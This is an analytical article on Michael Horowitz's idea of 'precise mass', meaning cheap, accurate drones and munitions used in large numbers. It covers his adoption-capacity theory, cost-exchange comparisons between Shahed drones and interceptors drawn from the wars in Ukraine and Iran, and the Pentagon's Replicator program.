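# Michael Horowitz on precise mass, drones and AI in war

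## What precise mass means and how it extends Horowitz's theory of military diffusion

Precise mass is the American political scientist Michael Horowitz's term for the use of cheap, accurate weapons and sensors in large numbers. He set out the idea in "Battles of Precise Mass", an October 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs. In his account, commanders for most of history tried to win by having more soldiers and equipment than the enemy. From the 1970s, the United States found that it could win with fewer weapons if they were accurate. Horowitz argues that accurate weapons have since become so cheap that middling states, and even militias, can have them in large numbers.

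Horowitz has taught at the University of Pennsylvania since 2007 and directs Perry World House, its institute for global affairs. He is also a senior fellow for technology and innovation at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to his curriculum vitae, he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities from April 2022 to August 2024, and ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The Foreign Affairs essay gives a fairly warm account of the Pentagon's first steps toward cheap weapons, but he had left government only two months before it came out. In May 2026 he wrote in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, that the Navy needed precise mass. The same month, on the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he complained that the Pentagon had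 been slow to scale up uses of AI that already worked.

An exquisite system is a very capable, expensive weapon that a military buys in small numbers, such as an F-35 fighter or a submarine. An attritable system is cheap enough that losing one matters little. Many attritable systems are one-way attack drones, uncrewed aircraft that explode when they hit their target. Horowitz puts the price of the best-known one, the Iranian Shahed-136, at $10,000 to $50,000, against $1 million to $2 million for an advanced American air-launched cruise missile. Analysts compare the two sides' spending using the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop an attacking weapon divided by what that weapon cost. When the ratio is above one, the defender is spending more than the attacker.

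Horowitz favors a high-low mix, a force that combines a few expensive, advanced systems with many that are cheap enough to lose. He does not think the cheap weapons make the expensive ones obsolete. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Stealth and Scale* that a swarm of accurate drones is no use against a submarine or stealth aircraft that nobody can find, and that cheap weapons can exhaust an enemy's defenses so that an expensive one gets through to the main target. Precise mass does not require AI, since it also includes remotely piloted drones.

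### From numbers to precision and back

In the 1970s the United States and its allies could not match the Soviet army in Europe tank for tank. The Pentagon's response included Assault Breaker, a program that combined sensors, early guidance systems and long-range weapons to destroy the second and later waves of a Soviet attack far behind the front, so that little would arrive to support the first wave if it broke through. Soviet officers called this combination the reconnaissance strike complex. It has three parts: surveillance to find a target, a platform such as a bomber or submarine to bring a weapon within range, and a munition accurate enough to destroy the target.

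The Cold War ended without a test, but one came in the 1991 war against Iraq. An American-led coalition with laser-guided bombs and satellite navigation routed a large, experienced army, and fewer than 200 Americans died. In the Second World War, Horowitz and Schwartz recall, fewer than one bomb in five fell within 1,000 feet of its target. After 1991, Washington concluded that it could rely on a smaller force. The air force and navy now have about a third as many aircraft and ships as they had in 1965, though each can strike far harder.

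Horowitz and Schwartz list several developments that together ended this American advantage: better manufacturing, the spread of know-how about precision guidance, access to commercial satellites, and growth in autonomy and AI. A government that once needed its own satellites to find a distant target can now buy the images. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz said that the war in Ukraine, the attacks in the Red Sea and the exchanges between Iran and Israel leave no doubt that the character of warfare has changed.

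That is a strong claim by his own standard. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) defines the character of warfare as the dominant way to fight and win in a given period. To meet that definition, cheap, accurate weapons would have to change who wins, or at least how they win, as well as spread to many more actors.

"Mass" also has two meanings here. Horowitz mostly means numbers. American doctrine, as an essay from the Hoover Institution points out, defines mass as concentrating the effects of combat power at the decisive place and time, and a force can do that with a few dozen good missiles. In the doctrinal sense, the United States never gave up mass after the 1970s but found a way to achieve it with fewer weapons. Horowitz makes the narrower and more easily checked claim that the need to own, lose and replace weapons in very large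 quantities has returned.

Others anticipated much of this. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *The Globalization of Precision Strike* summarizes an earlier report by the analyst Barry Watts, who found that for two decades only the United States had been able to use reconnaissance strike in distant theaters, contrary to forecasts made in the 1990s. Watts expected China, Russia and Iran to start eroding that lead, and speculated about a wider spread, including to armed groups like Hezbollah. The closest forerunner is T. X. Hammes, a strategist at the US National Defense University. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, predicted that small, smart and cheap weapons would challenge the "few and exquisite" systems of modern militaries and might come to dominate wars between great powers. Hammes went further than Horowitz, who expects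 the two kinds of weapon to work together. Joshi also wrote in The Economist, in *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield*, that mass still mattered, before the Foreign Affairs essay appeared.

Horowitz had made a similar argument himself, more tentatively, in the 2018 article, where he wrote that AI might "bring quantity back into the equation" through large numbers of networked robotic systems. He was thinking of swarms that algorithms would coordinate at machine speed, and he added that in the near to middle term the best use of AI might be to improve the platforms militaries already had. By 2024 his emphasis had moved to price and commercial parts, but he kept his earlier theory about who benefits when a new way of fighting appears.

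### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz published that theory in 2010 in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which won the best-book award of the International Studies Association's security section. The book is about major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading militaries turn their resources into fighting power. These changes involve doctrine and training as well as hardware. Every innovation has a demonstration point, when a first mover's action makes its potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states then have to respond. They can copy the innovation, look for a counter to it, ally with or against the state that has it, or stay out of the way.

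Adoption-capacity theory uses two demands of an innovation to explain which responses are common and which attempts succeed. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes how Horowitz measures these demands.

The first demand is financial intensity, the money a military needs to adopt an innovation. This depends mainly on the cost per unit. An innovation that draws on civilian technology costs a military less than one with purely military uses.

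The second factor, organizational capital, is harder to measure. Horowitz describes it as a stock of assets that help a military change, visible in its doctrine, education and training. He estimates it from three signs. He expects a military to adapt more easily if it defines its task broadly, which he judges from internal documents, and if it spends more on experiments, which he reads from budgets. He expects older militaries to adapt less easily, and he counts age from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost. To estimate how much organizational capital an innovation requires, he looks at how much the first mover had. A state with too little money or organizational capital may try to adopt the innovation and fail.

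In the balance of power, expensive innovations favor states that are already rich, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require extensive reorganization give the first mover a longer lead, because rivals cannot catch up just by buying the technology. They can also set back the strongest military of the day, which has the most to reorganize.

| Money required | Organizational change required | Who tends to gain | First mover's lead | Case in the 2010 book |
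|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Rich states that can also reorganize | Long | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states | Shorter | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Newer, more flexible actors | Long | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Almost anyone, at the expense of established powers | Short | None |

Battleships, the book's other main case, sit in the middle on both counts.

The aircraft carrier is an example of the theory. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was also the best navy in the world at using battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and worked out that a carrier was a mobile airfield with striking power of its own. To copy them, a navy also had to learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea and coordinate them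 with the rest of the fleet. In the 2018 article, Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and that China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. Most navies never tried and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers, a choice Horowitz calls "vastly more preferred", as quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

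The Yale reviewer criticizes the carrier case because Horowitz defines successful adoption so strictly that France does not qualify, even though it has a working carrier of a somewhat smaller type. A yes-or-no variable does not capture partial adoption, which is what one would expect to see with drones.

### Where cheap weapons fit

Horowitz does not name adoption-capacity theory in the Foreign Affairs essay or in *Stealth and Scale*, but he comes close in the latter. He and Schwartz give three reasons there why precision strike stayed rare for so long: a state needed several technologies at once, most of them were expensive, and using them together took trained people and suitable doctrine. They write that many countries lacked the "organizational capital". These are the variables from his 2010 theory under nearly the same names. Applying that theory to precise mass is still an inference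 from his work, and it gives a less clear-cut answer than the Foreign Affairs essay does.

The financial side of Horowitz's theory seems to apply to precise mass in a straightforward way. Unit costs have fallen and much of the technology is commercial. Under the theory, both should speed its spread and help weaker actors, and the early users fit that prediction. Ukraine has only the world's 57th-largest economy by Horowitz and Schwartz's count, yet by late 2024 it could build four million drones a year. Iran, which American defense intelligence described in 2019 as lacking a modern air force, became a major supplier of drones. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, have used Iranian designs against shipping in the Red Sea.

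But the theory measures cost per unit, and mass requires many units. The Yale reviewer makes the general objection by noting that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, which doesn't tell us how powerful either is relative to the other. This is a serious gap when the theory is applied to precise mass. Horowitz puts the cost of a long-range Ukrainian strike drone at up to $30,000, so ten thousand would cost up to $300 million, the price of about 150 American cruise missiles at $2 million each. That is easy for a rich state to afford but not for a militia. Falling prices have spread precision very widely, but mass less so, because mass also requires factories and a supply of parts. Horowitz himself worries that China can produce weapons far faster than the United States.

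Established militaries should struggle with the organizational side. In the 2018 article, Horowitz adapted the theory to AI and predicted that leading militaries would resist any use of it that replaced small numbers of crewed aircraft with large numbers of networked machines, because such a change threatens the jobs that carry status and lead to promotion. He pointed to the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate and which had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. He also cited the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, which the Pentagon declined to fund further. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone video, met less resistance because it did not replace anyone.

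Still, the theory does not give one clear forecast for the United States. The Pentagon spends heavily on experiments, which should help adoption, but its services are old in Horowitz's sense, with no change of regime behind them, which should hurt it. Horowitz rates the Marines' range of tasks as broader than the Army's, so the Marines should move first. The reasoning can also become circular. The Yale reviewer warns that it is easy to infer organizational capital from success, and inferring a lack of it from failure is just as easy. If the Pentagon is slow to buy cheap drones, citing a lack of organizational capital explains nothing unless someone measured that capital beforehand.

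How much reorganization precise mass requires probably depends on who uses it. An armed group can fire a few one-way attack drones at a tanker with little reorganization, but an army that uses thousands of drones a week, and changes tactics as the enemy learns to jam them, has to reorganize a great deal. The first case belongs in the bottom row of the table, for which the 2010 book has no example. The second is closer to suicide bombing, which was cheap but organizationally hard. Older and previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Part of the difficulty, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly, was finding people willing to kill themselves for the organization. One-way attack drones need no such recruits, so the organizational barrier for militias may have fallen along with the price.

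Ukraine is a weaker test of adoption-capacity theory than it appears. The theory covers whether a state can adopt new weapons, not how badly it wants them. A country under invasion wants them very badly, and war disrupts peacetime routines, so one cannot separate the effect of cheap parts from the effect of the invasion by looking at Ukraine alone. Horowitz claims only that capacity is necessary for adoption, which Ukraine's record does not contradict, but a rich country at peace would be a harder test.

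*The Shahed Lesson*, a From Balloons to Drones commentary on the Iranian drone, argues that strong states now imitate weaker ones because fighter jets and missiles have become so expensive that major powers want alternatives. This is compatible with adoption-capacity theory but makes it harder to apply, because Horowitz estimates an innovation's organizational demands from its first mover, and precise mass has no obvious one. Iran developed the Shahed, but Ukraine and Russia made it routine to use drones in large numbers.

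### What the data on precision strike can show

Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, have tried to measure how well the old barriers held. Their academic paper, *To compete or strategically retreat?* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2025), scores countries from 1980 to 2017 on eight parts of the reconnaissance strike complex: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighter aircraft, submarines, precision-guided munitions, satellites, and assets for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The scores reflect sophistication, through features such as range, payload and speed, but not quantity, so a navy with fifty submarines scores no higher than one with five of the same kind.

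By this measure the United States has held a large lead since at least the late 1980s. Realists in international relations expect states to copy whatever wins wars, so they would have predicted a rush to imitate the Americans after 1991, but the capability spread slowly. Horowitz and Schwartz explain this with an inverted U, in which states have the most reason to compete when their rivals are moderately capable, because they can hope to catch up or pull ahead. A state with weak rivals has little need to compete, and when a rival is very far ahead, matching it looks hopeless and the money is better spent elsewhere. This fits the data, in which states with moderately capable rivals had more than double the reconnaissance strike capability of states whose rivals were very weak or very strong.

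In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz draw the policy lesson that America's lead "likely deterred some countries from competing symmetrically", or building the same kinds of weapon. The word "likely" is needed because the statistics show which states built less, but not why. As evidence of motive, they quote Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guard from 2007 to 2019 and said that asymmetric warfare was Iran's way to confront an enemy with better technology. His statement is good evidence about Iran. It also suggests that the American lead redirected the competition more than it stopped it, and in Iran's case part of it went into cheap drones.

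The dataset contains almost no evidence about precise mass. It ends in 2017, five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its scoring would give a country almost no credit for building a million simple drones, so Ukraine could transform its striking power and barely move in the rankings. The data are useful as a baseline because they support Horowitz's claim that high-end precision was rare and stayed rare, and the argument that this later changed depends on that claim. Testing whether quantity now matters as much as he thinks would require other data, such as production, losses and hits per dollar.

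If the inverted U carries over to cheap weapons, which nobody has yet shown, a US lead in attritable systems might deter far fewer rivals than the US lead in stealth bombers did. Cheap precision narrows the gap between strong and weak states, which would put more countries in the middle of the curve. Countries there face rivals they can hope to match, and they compete hardest.

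## How cheap, accurate weapons change the fighting: the evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Horowitz claims four advantages for precise mass in battle. Cheap weapons lower the cost of each target an army hits. They usually cost less than the weapons that stop them. Large salvos of them exhaust a defense so that better weapons get through. A country can build enough of them to keep fighting for years. The wars in Ukraine and Iran support the last claim most clearly. The second claim was true in 2022 but has become much less so in Ukraine, which now has interceptors that cost less than the drones they destroy.

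### Kinds of drone

In *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (March 2026), Horowitz and Kahn argued that the word "drone" is too broad because people use it for machines with little in common. A Turkish TB2 circles at high altitude with sensors and missiles, can cost millions of dollars, and does the job of a surveillance plane or attack helicopter. A Shahed does the job of a cruise missile. Small quadcopters scout, while first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit soldiers and vehicles near the front. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to describe each machine by the older weapon it complements or replaces, and by how attritable it is, meaning how readily a military can accept losing it.

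He treats most cheap weapons as complements to existing ones. On the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Autonomous Ukraine*, he said that FPV drones now cause many of the casualties that artillery used to cause, but that armies still need artillery and machine guns because drones add "another layer of systems" to the battlefield. This is the reasoning behind his high-low mix. It also means that armies can't pay for drones by giving up artillery, so even cheap drones are an extra expense.

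### The cost of each hit

The usual figure for the price of a Shahed-136, $35,000, is uncertain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington chose it in *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* as the midpoint between the lowest estimate and the commonly cited $50,000. Scharre (2026), a defense analyst, mentions recent estimates of $7,000. According to United24 Media's *From 300k to 70k how Russia mass produced cheaper Shahed drones*, Russia at first paid more than $370,000 for each drone, and domestic production later cut the price to about $70,000.

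The comparison below is an illustration, not Horowitz's own calculation. In it, one Shahed in five gets through, based on Horowitz and Kahn's statement that Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80 percent. The cruise missile is a hypothetical composite. Its $1.5 million price is the middle of Horowitz's range for an American cruise missile, its warhead weight is that of Russia's Kh-22, and its 80 percent arrival rate is an assumption.

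| | Shahed-136 | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $35,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Share that arrives | 20% | 80% |
| Cost per arrival | $175,000 | $1,875,000 |
| Warhead | 50 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Cost per kilogram delivered | $3,500 | $1,875 |

The Shahed is almost eleven times cheaper than the missile per arrival but nearly twice as expensive per kilogram of warhead. If the missile's warhead weighed less than about 540 kilograms, the Shahed would be cheaper per kilogram too.

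CSIS found the same pattern in Ukrainian air force reports on more than 19,000 missiles and drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. Only about one Shahed in ten reached its target, so each hit cost Russia roughly $350,000, compared with about $1 million for the Kh-22, probably its most cost-effective missile. But a Shahed carries a much smaller warhead, so it cost about seven times more than the Kh-22 per kilogram delivered.

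The right measure depends on the target. A 50-kilogram warhead can wreck a transformer or a parked aircraft, but it will not bring down a large bridge, and several small explosions do not do the same damage as one large one. Russia has been trying to overcome this limit. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a Russian version of the drone with two warheads that together weigh almost 230 pounds (about 104 kilograms). If the drone's price and the share that get through stayed the same, this would halve the cost per kilogram delivered.

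The share of drones that get through varies widely. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives figures from 5 percent in some attacks to 66 percent on August 9, 2025. At the prices in the table, the Shahed is cheaper per arrival than the cruise missile as long as at least about one in 54 gets through. *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East* reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 941 Iranian drones in the 2026 war and failed to stop 65, or one in 14. Israel did far better in June 2025, shooting down 1,050 of 1,052 Iranian drones according to Die Weltwoche's *Between revolution and illusion*. At that rate, each arrival would have cost Iran more than $18 million. Cruise missiles would also have had trouble getting through Israel's defenses, but whether drones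 deliver a cheaper hit, as Horowitz claims, depends on who is defending.

At the front, cheap weapons have a bigger advantage. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that the price of one American Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, that makes 13 hits.

### What it costs to stop a drone

In an October 2026 interview with Joe Plenzler, *How Far Behind is the US when it comes to Drone Warfare*, Horowitz again compared the $35,000 Shahed with the $4 million Patriot missile that American forces and their partners have used to shoot it down. Horowitz and Kahn also give a price for the Coyote, a cheaper interceptor, and Scharre adds the Merops, an interceptor drone. The ratios below assume that the defender fires one interceptor at each Shahed.

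| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $35,000 Shahed | Ratio against a $7,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4,000,000 | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

At the usual price estimates, a Merops interceptor costs less than the Shahed drone it shoots down. But the attacker regains the cost advantage if the defender needs three interceptors for each drone, or if the lowest estimates of the Shahed's price are right.

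Horowitz's larger-scale example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles. A report he cites put the cost at about $80 million for Iran and $1 billion for Israel and its partners, a cost-exchange ratio of 12.5 in Iran's favor. But the defenders stopped almost everything, and the attack did little damage. By October, according to Die Weltwoche, Iran had shifted its emphasis from drones to ballistic missiles.

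The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Scharre reports that Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3 early warning aircraft worth $300 million, which left the United States with 15. Ten Patriots to save it would have cost far less than the aircraft. People matter more than aircraft, and one Iranian drone attack killed six American service members. A rich country can sensibly pay 114 times the price of a drone to stop it, as long as it has enough interceptors, because a Patriot fired at a Shahed can't then be used against a ballistic missile.

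Horowitz and Kahn also make this argument from the scarcity of interceptors, and that case is stronger than the one from price. By March 2, within days of the start of the Iran war, the Emirates had counted 174 ballistic missiles, 8 cruise missiles and 689 drones. Lockheed Martin had made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. On March 5 Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, said that forces in the Middle East had used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022. Scharre writes that by June the United States had used about half of its Patriots and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, and that replacing them would take years.

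Drones explain only part of that shortage, because the depletion figures also include interceptors used against ballistic missiles, an older and more expensive kind of weapon. THAAD defends against ballistic missiles, so Shaheds did not use up its interceptors. Horowitz and Kahn, though, call Iran's ballistic missiles inexpensive and count them as part of the same strategy of outlasting the defenders.

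Ukraine has done the most to make defense affordable. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how it started in 2022 by firing missiles worth over $1 million at Shaheds, a cost ratio of roughly 26 to one. The next year it mounted thousands of microphones on towers and poles to detect the Shahed's engine, and used the warnings to send out trucks with searchlights and heavy machine guns. By 2025 it had interceptor drones that cost about $1,000 each. That price excludes the radar, software and trained crews needed to direct them, and the army also wants those crews at the front. Even so, CSIS's *Drone Saturation* credits Ukraine with maintaining a favorable cost-exchange ratio, though doing so used up many Western interceptors.

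Russia kept changing the drone in response. *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent that May. Russia then fitted antennas that were harder to jam and changed its tactics. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* later put the share getting through at nearly 20 percent. Russia also added a jet engine to outrun interceptors, but found that the original airframe was too weak for the speed. In 2026 it introduced two new models, one shaped much like a cruise missile. A jet engine and a stronger airframe probably also make the drone more expensive, so a good, cheap defense can still help the defender by raising the price of each attack, even when it stops fewer drones.

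In his 2024 essay, Horowitz wrote that defense was much more expensive than attack "at present" and suggested that lasers might one day make it cheaper. Ukraine instead made it cheaper with machine guns and drones.

### Exhausting a defense and outlasting an enemy

The argument about salvos is that weapons get through once the defender runs out of interceptors. For example, if a city has 50 interceptors ready and each stops one weapon, the first 50 Shaheds, which cost $1.75 million in total, hit nothing, but any missile that arrives after them meets no defense. Davis takes the general version of this argument from Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who modeled missile fights between fleets. In Hughes's equations, once a salvo exceeds what the defender can intercept, a weaker fleet that fires first can destroy a stronger one.

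Russia sends Shahed drones together with more expensive missiles, including hypersonic ones, so that Ukrainian commanders have to decide quickly which targets on a crowded radar screen to shoot at with Patriot missiles. Kostiuk and colleagues add that Russia uses the drones to locate air defense launchers and then fires missiles at the launchers. Russia also sends foam decoys. When 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Dutch F-35s fired missiles costing nearly $2 million each at decoys worth about $10,000.

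It is harder to show how much this helps. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that in 2025, 40 to 50 percent of drones got through on days with 100 to 200 drones, but only 5 percent did in some of the large attacks and those deep into Ukraine. If saturation worked as simply as in the example, a larger share should get through in larger raids, though the longer routes may account for the difference. Russia's better missiles might also have gotten through without the drones. In the CSIS data for 2022 to 2024, about 90 percent of Iskander-M ballistic missiles and 95 percent of Kh-22s reached their targets. The Shaheds may have contributed to those rates, but nobody has measured by how much.

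The evidence on endurance is clearer. Russia launched about 200 Shahed-type drones a week in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. In 2026 it said it was aiming to build up to 1,000 a day. Lockheed, by comparison, hopes to increase production of its most advanced anti-ship missiles to about 500 a year. *Ghost in the Machine* quotes a British think tank's estimate that Ukraine was losing around 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and Ukraine kept fighting. No country could lose expensive, advanced systems at anything like that rate. Ukraine's drones come from many dispersed workshops, which Russian strikes have not managed to put out of action. But both sides have this endurance, so it has probably done more to prolong the war than to decide it.

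### Ukraine in 2026

*How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, published by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in June 2026, made the strongest case so far that cheap weapons can change the direction of a war. They gave drones much of the credit for Ukraine’s recapture of 78 square miles in five days that February, an area slightly larger than Washington, D.C. Ukrainian drones could now hit roads, radars and jammers 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front, which made it harder for Russia to supply its troops or detect attacks.

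Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026), in *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, also concluded that drones at all ranges had changed the war's momentum. Only seven months earlier, Kirichenko (2025) had made the opposite claim in the title of an Atlantic Council article, *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*. An advantage that can shift that fast is stronger evidence of which side is adapting better at the moment than of how drones affect war in general. Ukraine's drones also depend on other systems, and Horowitz stressed the country's heavy reliance on Starlink satellites in the October interview.

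His production figures should be read with care. The June article estimates that Ukraine made four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and would make five to six million in 2026, and in October he used six million. On *Autonomous Ukraine*, a few months before the June article, he had estimated the previous year's output at almost two million. All these totals also combine types of machines that he wants people to distinguish, so a $500 quadcopter counts as much as a long-range strike drone.

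Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones are more consistent. Horowitz gave 70 percent on the podcast and 75 to 85 percent in June, while an essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) attributed 80 percent of Russian casualties and 90 percent of destroyed Russian armored vehicles to Ukrainian drones. These shares partly reflect which other weapons an army has, because a side that is short of shells will inflict more of the casualties with drones, even if shells would have worked as well.

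The results at sea are more striking. By Scharre's count, Ukraine sank 13 Russian ships in the first two years of the war and damaged dozens more. It used a mixture of weapons. Anti-ship missiles sank the flagship, the *Moskva*, in 2022, while drone boats, which cost about $300,000 each, later helped drive the fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk and then struck it there too. In 2025 drone boats armed with missiles shot down a Russian helicopter and fighter aircraft. Ukraine has hardly any navy and does not control the Black Sea, but its grain ships can sail, which is a strategic success.

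### The argument over how much has changed

Horowitz uses the word "revolutionary" more carefully than many of the people who cite him. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the 1990s debate about whether precision weapons were a revolution got lost in arguments over the definition. He says that a great deal has changed, but not everything.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), made the skeptics' case before the large drone battles. It describes drones as one more round in a long contest between hiding and finding, in which air defenses and jamming can beat drones that lack support from other forces. Ukraine used the TB2 drone to great effect early in 2022, but it soon became vulnerable to such defenses. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), by the defense analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, found that drones had transformed the battlefield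 in Ukraine but had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each kept adapting to the other. People still flew most of the drones, and small warheads kept their effects local.

Much of this is compatible with Horowitz's view, since a weapon can change how armies fight without determining who wins. Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. Scharre concludes that methods matter more than equipment. Horowitz agrees that the side that works out how to use a weapon best will win.

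Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, goes further and calls drones strategically irrelevant in Ukraine and Gaza because they cannot take or hold territory. That test is too strict, since artillery cannot hold ground either. *Ghost in the Machine* makes a more serious objection, that when evenly matched countries fight for survival, the war escalates until only large numbers of people can settle it. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, after four years of building drones by the million, fits that view.

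Davis complains that Horowitz's 2024 essay never explains what cheap drones do to mass in the older sense of concentrated force. An army needs to gather troops to take a position, but on a battlefield full of cheap sensors and weapons, troops who gather get killed. Davis argues that units must stay scattered, come together briefly for the assault and scatter again. This argument fills a gap, because Horowitz says less about how soldiers can still move.

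It is unclear whether mobile offensives can work again despite drones. Dougherty wrote in *Achieving Breakthrough* (October 2026) that drones were still destroying tanks near the Ukrainian front and stopping mobile offensives, and that Ukrainian drone crews had quickly beaten NATO armored units in exercises. Dougherty thinks maneuver can recover, but with new kinds of vehicles. Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* cautions that the NATO troops in one such exercise had never had to adapt to drones, so their defeat shows what happens to an unprepared army.

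Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst, doubts that Ukraine is a good guide to other wars. Bronk notes in Foreign Affairs that neither side controls the air and that both lost much of their armor and many of their best troops early on. Since mid-2023, small groups of infantry have had to probe fixed defenses through minefields, which suits short-range quadcopters very well. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, rejects the idea that drones merely stand in for weapons Ukraine lacks. In an April 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Zagorodnyuk argues that drones have changed doctrine, the structure of forces and the relationship between industry and the front. Iran's campaign supports Horowitz, at least for long-range weapons, because it strained the defenders under conditions very different from Ukraine's.

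A war over Taiwan would differ again because of the distances involved. The FPV drones that do so much of the killing in Ukraine fly only tens of kilometers, and even a Shahed, with a range of about 2,000 kilometers, could not reach Taiwan from Guam. Horowitz and Plenzler discussed the American "hellscape" concept, which would fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons to slow an invasion. That plan avoids the distance problem only if the weapons are already near the strait when the fighting starts.

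## Replicator and the difficulty of buying cheap weapons in quantity

Replicator was the Pentagon's main effort to get such weapons to the Pacific before a war. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on August 28, 2023, and promised thousands of attritable autonomous systems by August 2025. Two months before that deadline, the military had apparently received only hundreds.

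Horowitz is judging his own work when he discusses Replicator. In Schneider's early 2025 interview, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he said that he "helped drive" it and has biases. *Move Fast and Scale*, the June 2026 history of the program by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, gives more detail about his part. By their account, a small team had to work out in the summer of 2023 whether the services could field thousands of drones within two years, starting from projects they already had. They call Horowitz's advice "especially influential". The team concluded that enough of the technology was ready, so Horowitz helped judge the goal achievable as well as arguing for it.

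### How the program worked

Replicator tried to move existing drone projects from working prototype to mass production, a gap that Pentagon officials call the valley of death. The services nominated systems they were already developing, regional commands confirmed the need for them, and Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose which to support. These steps normally happen one after another and take one to two years. Officials ran them side by side, and Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work, while the services kept control of their own contracts.

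The Pentagon kept most of the list of Replicator systems secret. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) names the systems that officials have confirmed, including the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone, and three other aerial drones: the Altius-600, the Ghost-X and the C-100. The first deliveries came in May 2024. That November the Pentagon announced a second batch, with more emphasis on software that would let different kinds of drone work together.

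Hicks's team expected to need about $500 million a year for two years. Horowitz told Schneider that moving 0.05 percent of the defense budget took more than 40 briefings to Congress. Hicks had publicly put the share at 0.5 percent, but $500 million is about 0.06 percent of a budget of roughly $850 billion, so Horowitz's figure is about right.

Replicator's funding history supports his complaint. The Pentagon had already submitted its 2024 budget when Hicks announced Replicator, so it asked Congress for permission to "reprogram" $300 million, or move it from one approved purpose to another. Four committees would have had to review the request. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators instead canceled the money in the old accounts and wrote it into the 2024 defense bill, which passed in March 2024, almost six months late. Congress then passed no regular defense budget for 2025.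 A separate spending law supplied $500 million in July 2025, a month before Replicator's deadline.

### What it delivered

In his October 2024 essay, Horowitz reported Hicks's assessment that Replicator was on track to meet its goal. Hicks repeated that assessment in January 2025, just before leaving office. Scharre wrote in June 2026 that the program had "yielded only hundreds".

The evidence for that often-repeated number is limited. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to one former defense official. Hicks and Sherman cite a former military official at the Defense Innovation Unit, possibly the same person, who said that hundreds of systems had arrived by June 2025 and that thousands more were on contract. MeriTalk reported much the same from officials familiar with the program. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the exact count is classified. Replicator very probably missed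 its target. Hicks and Sherman, who have reason to claim success, write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by the deadline, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress only that the program had made "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands.

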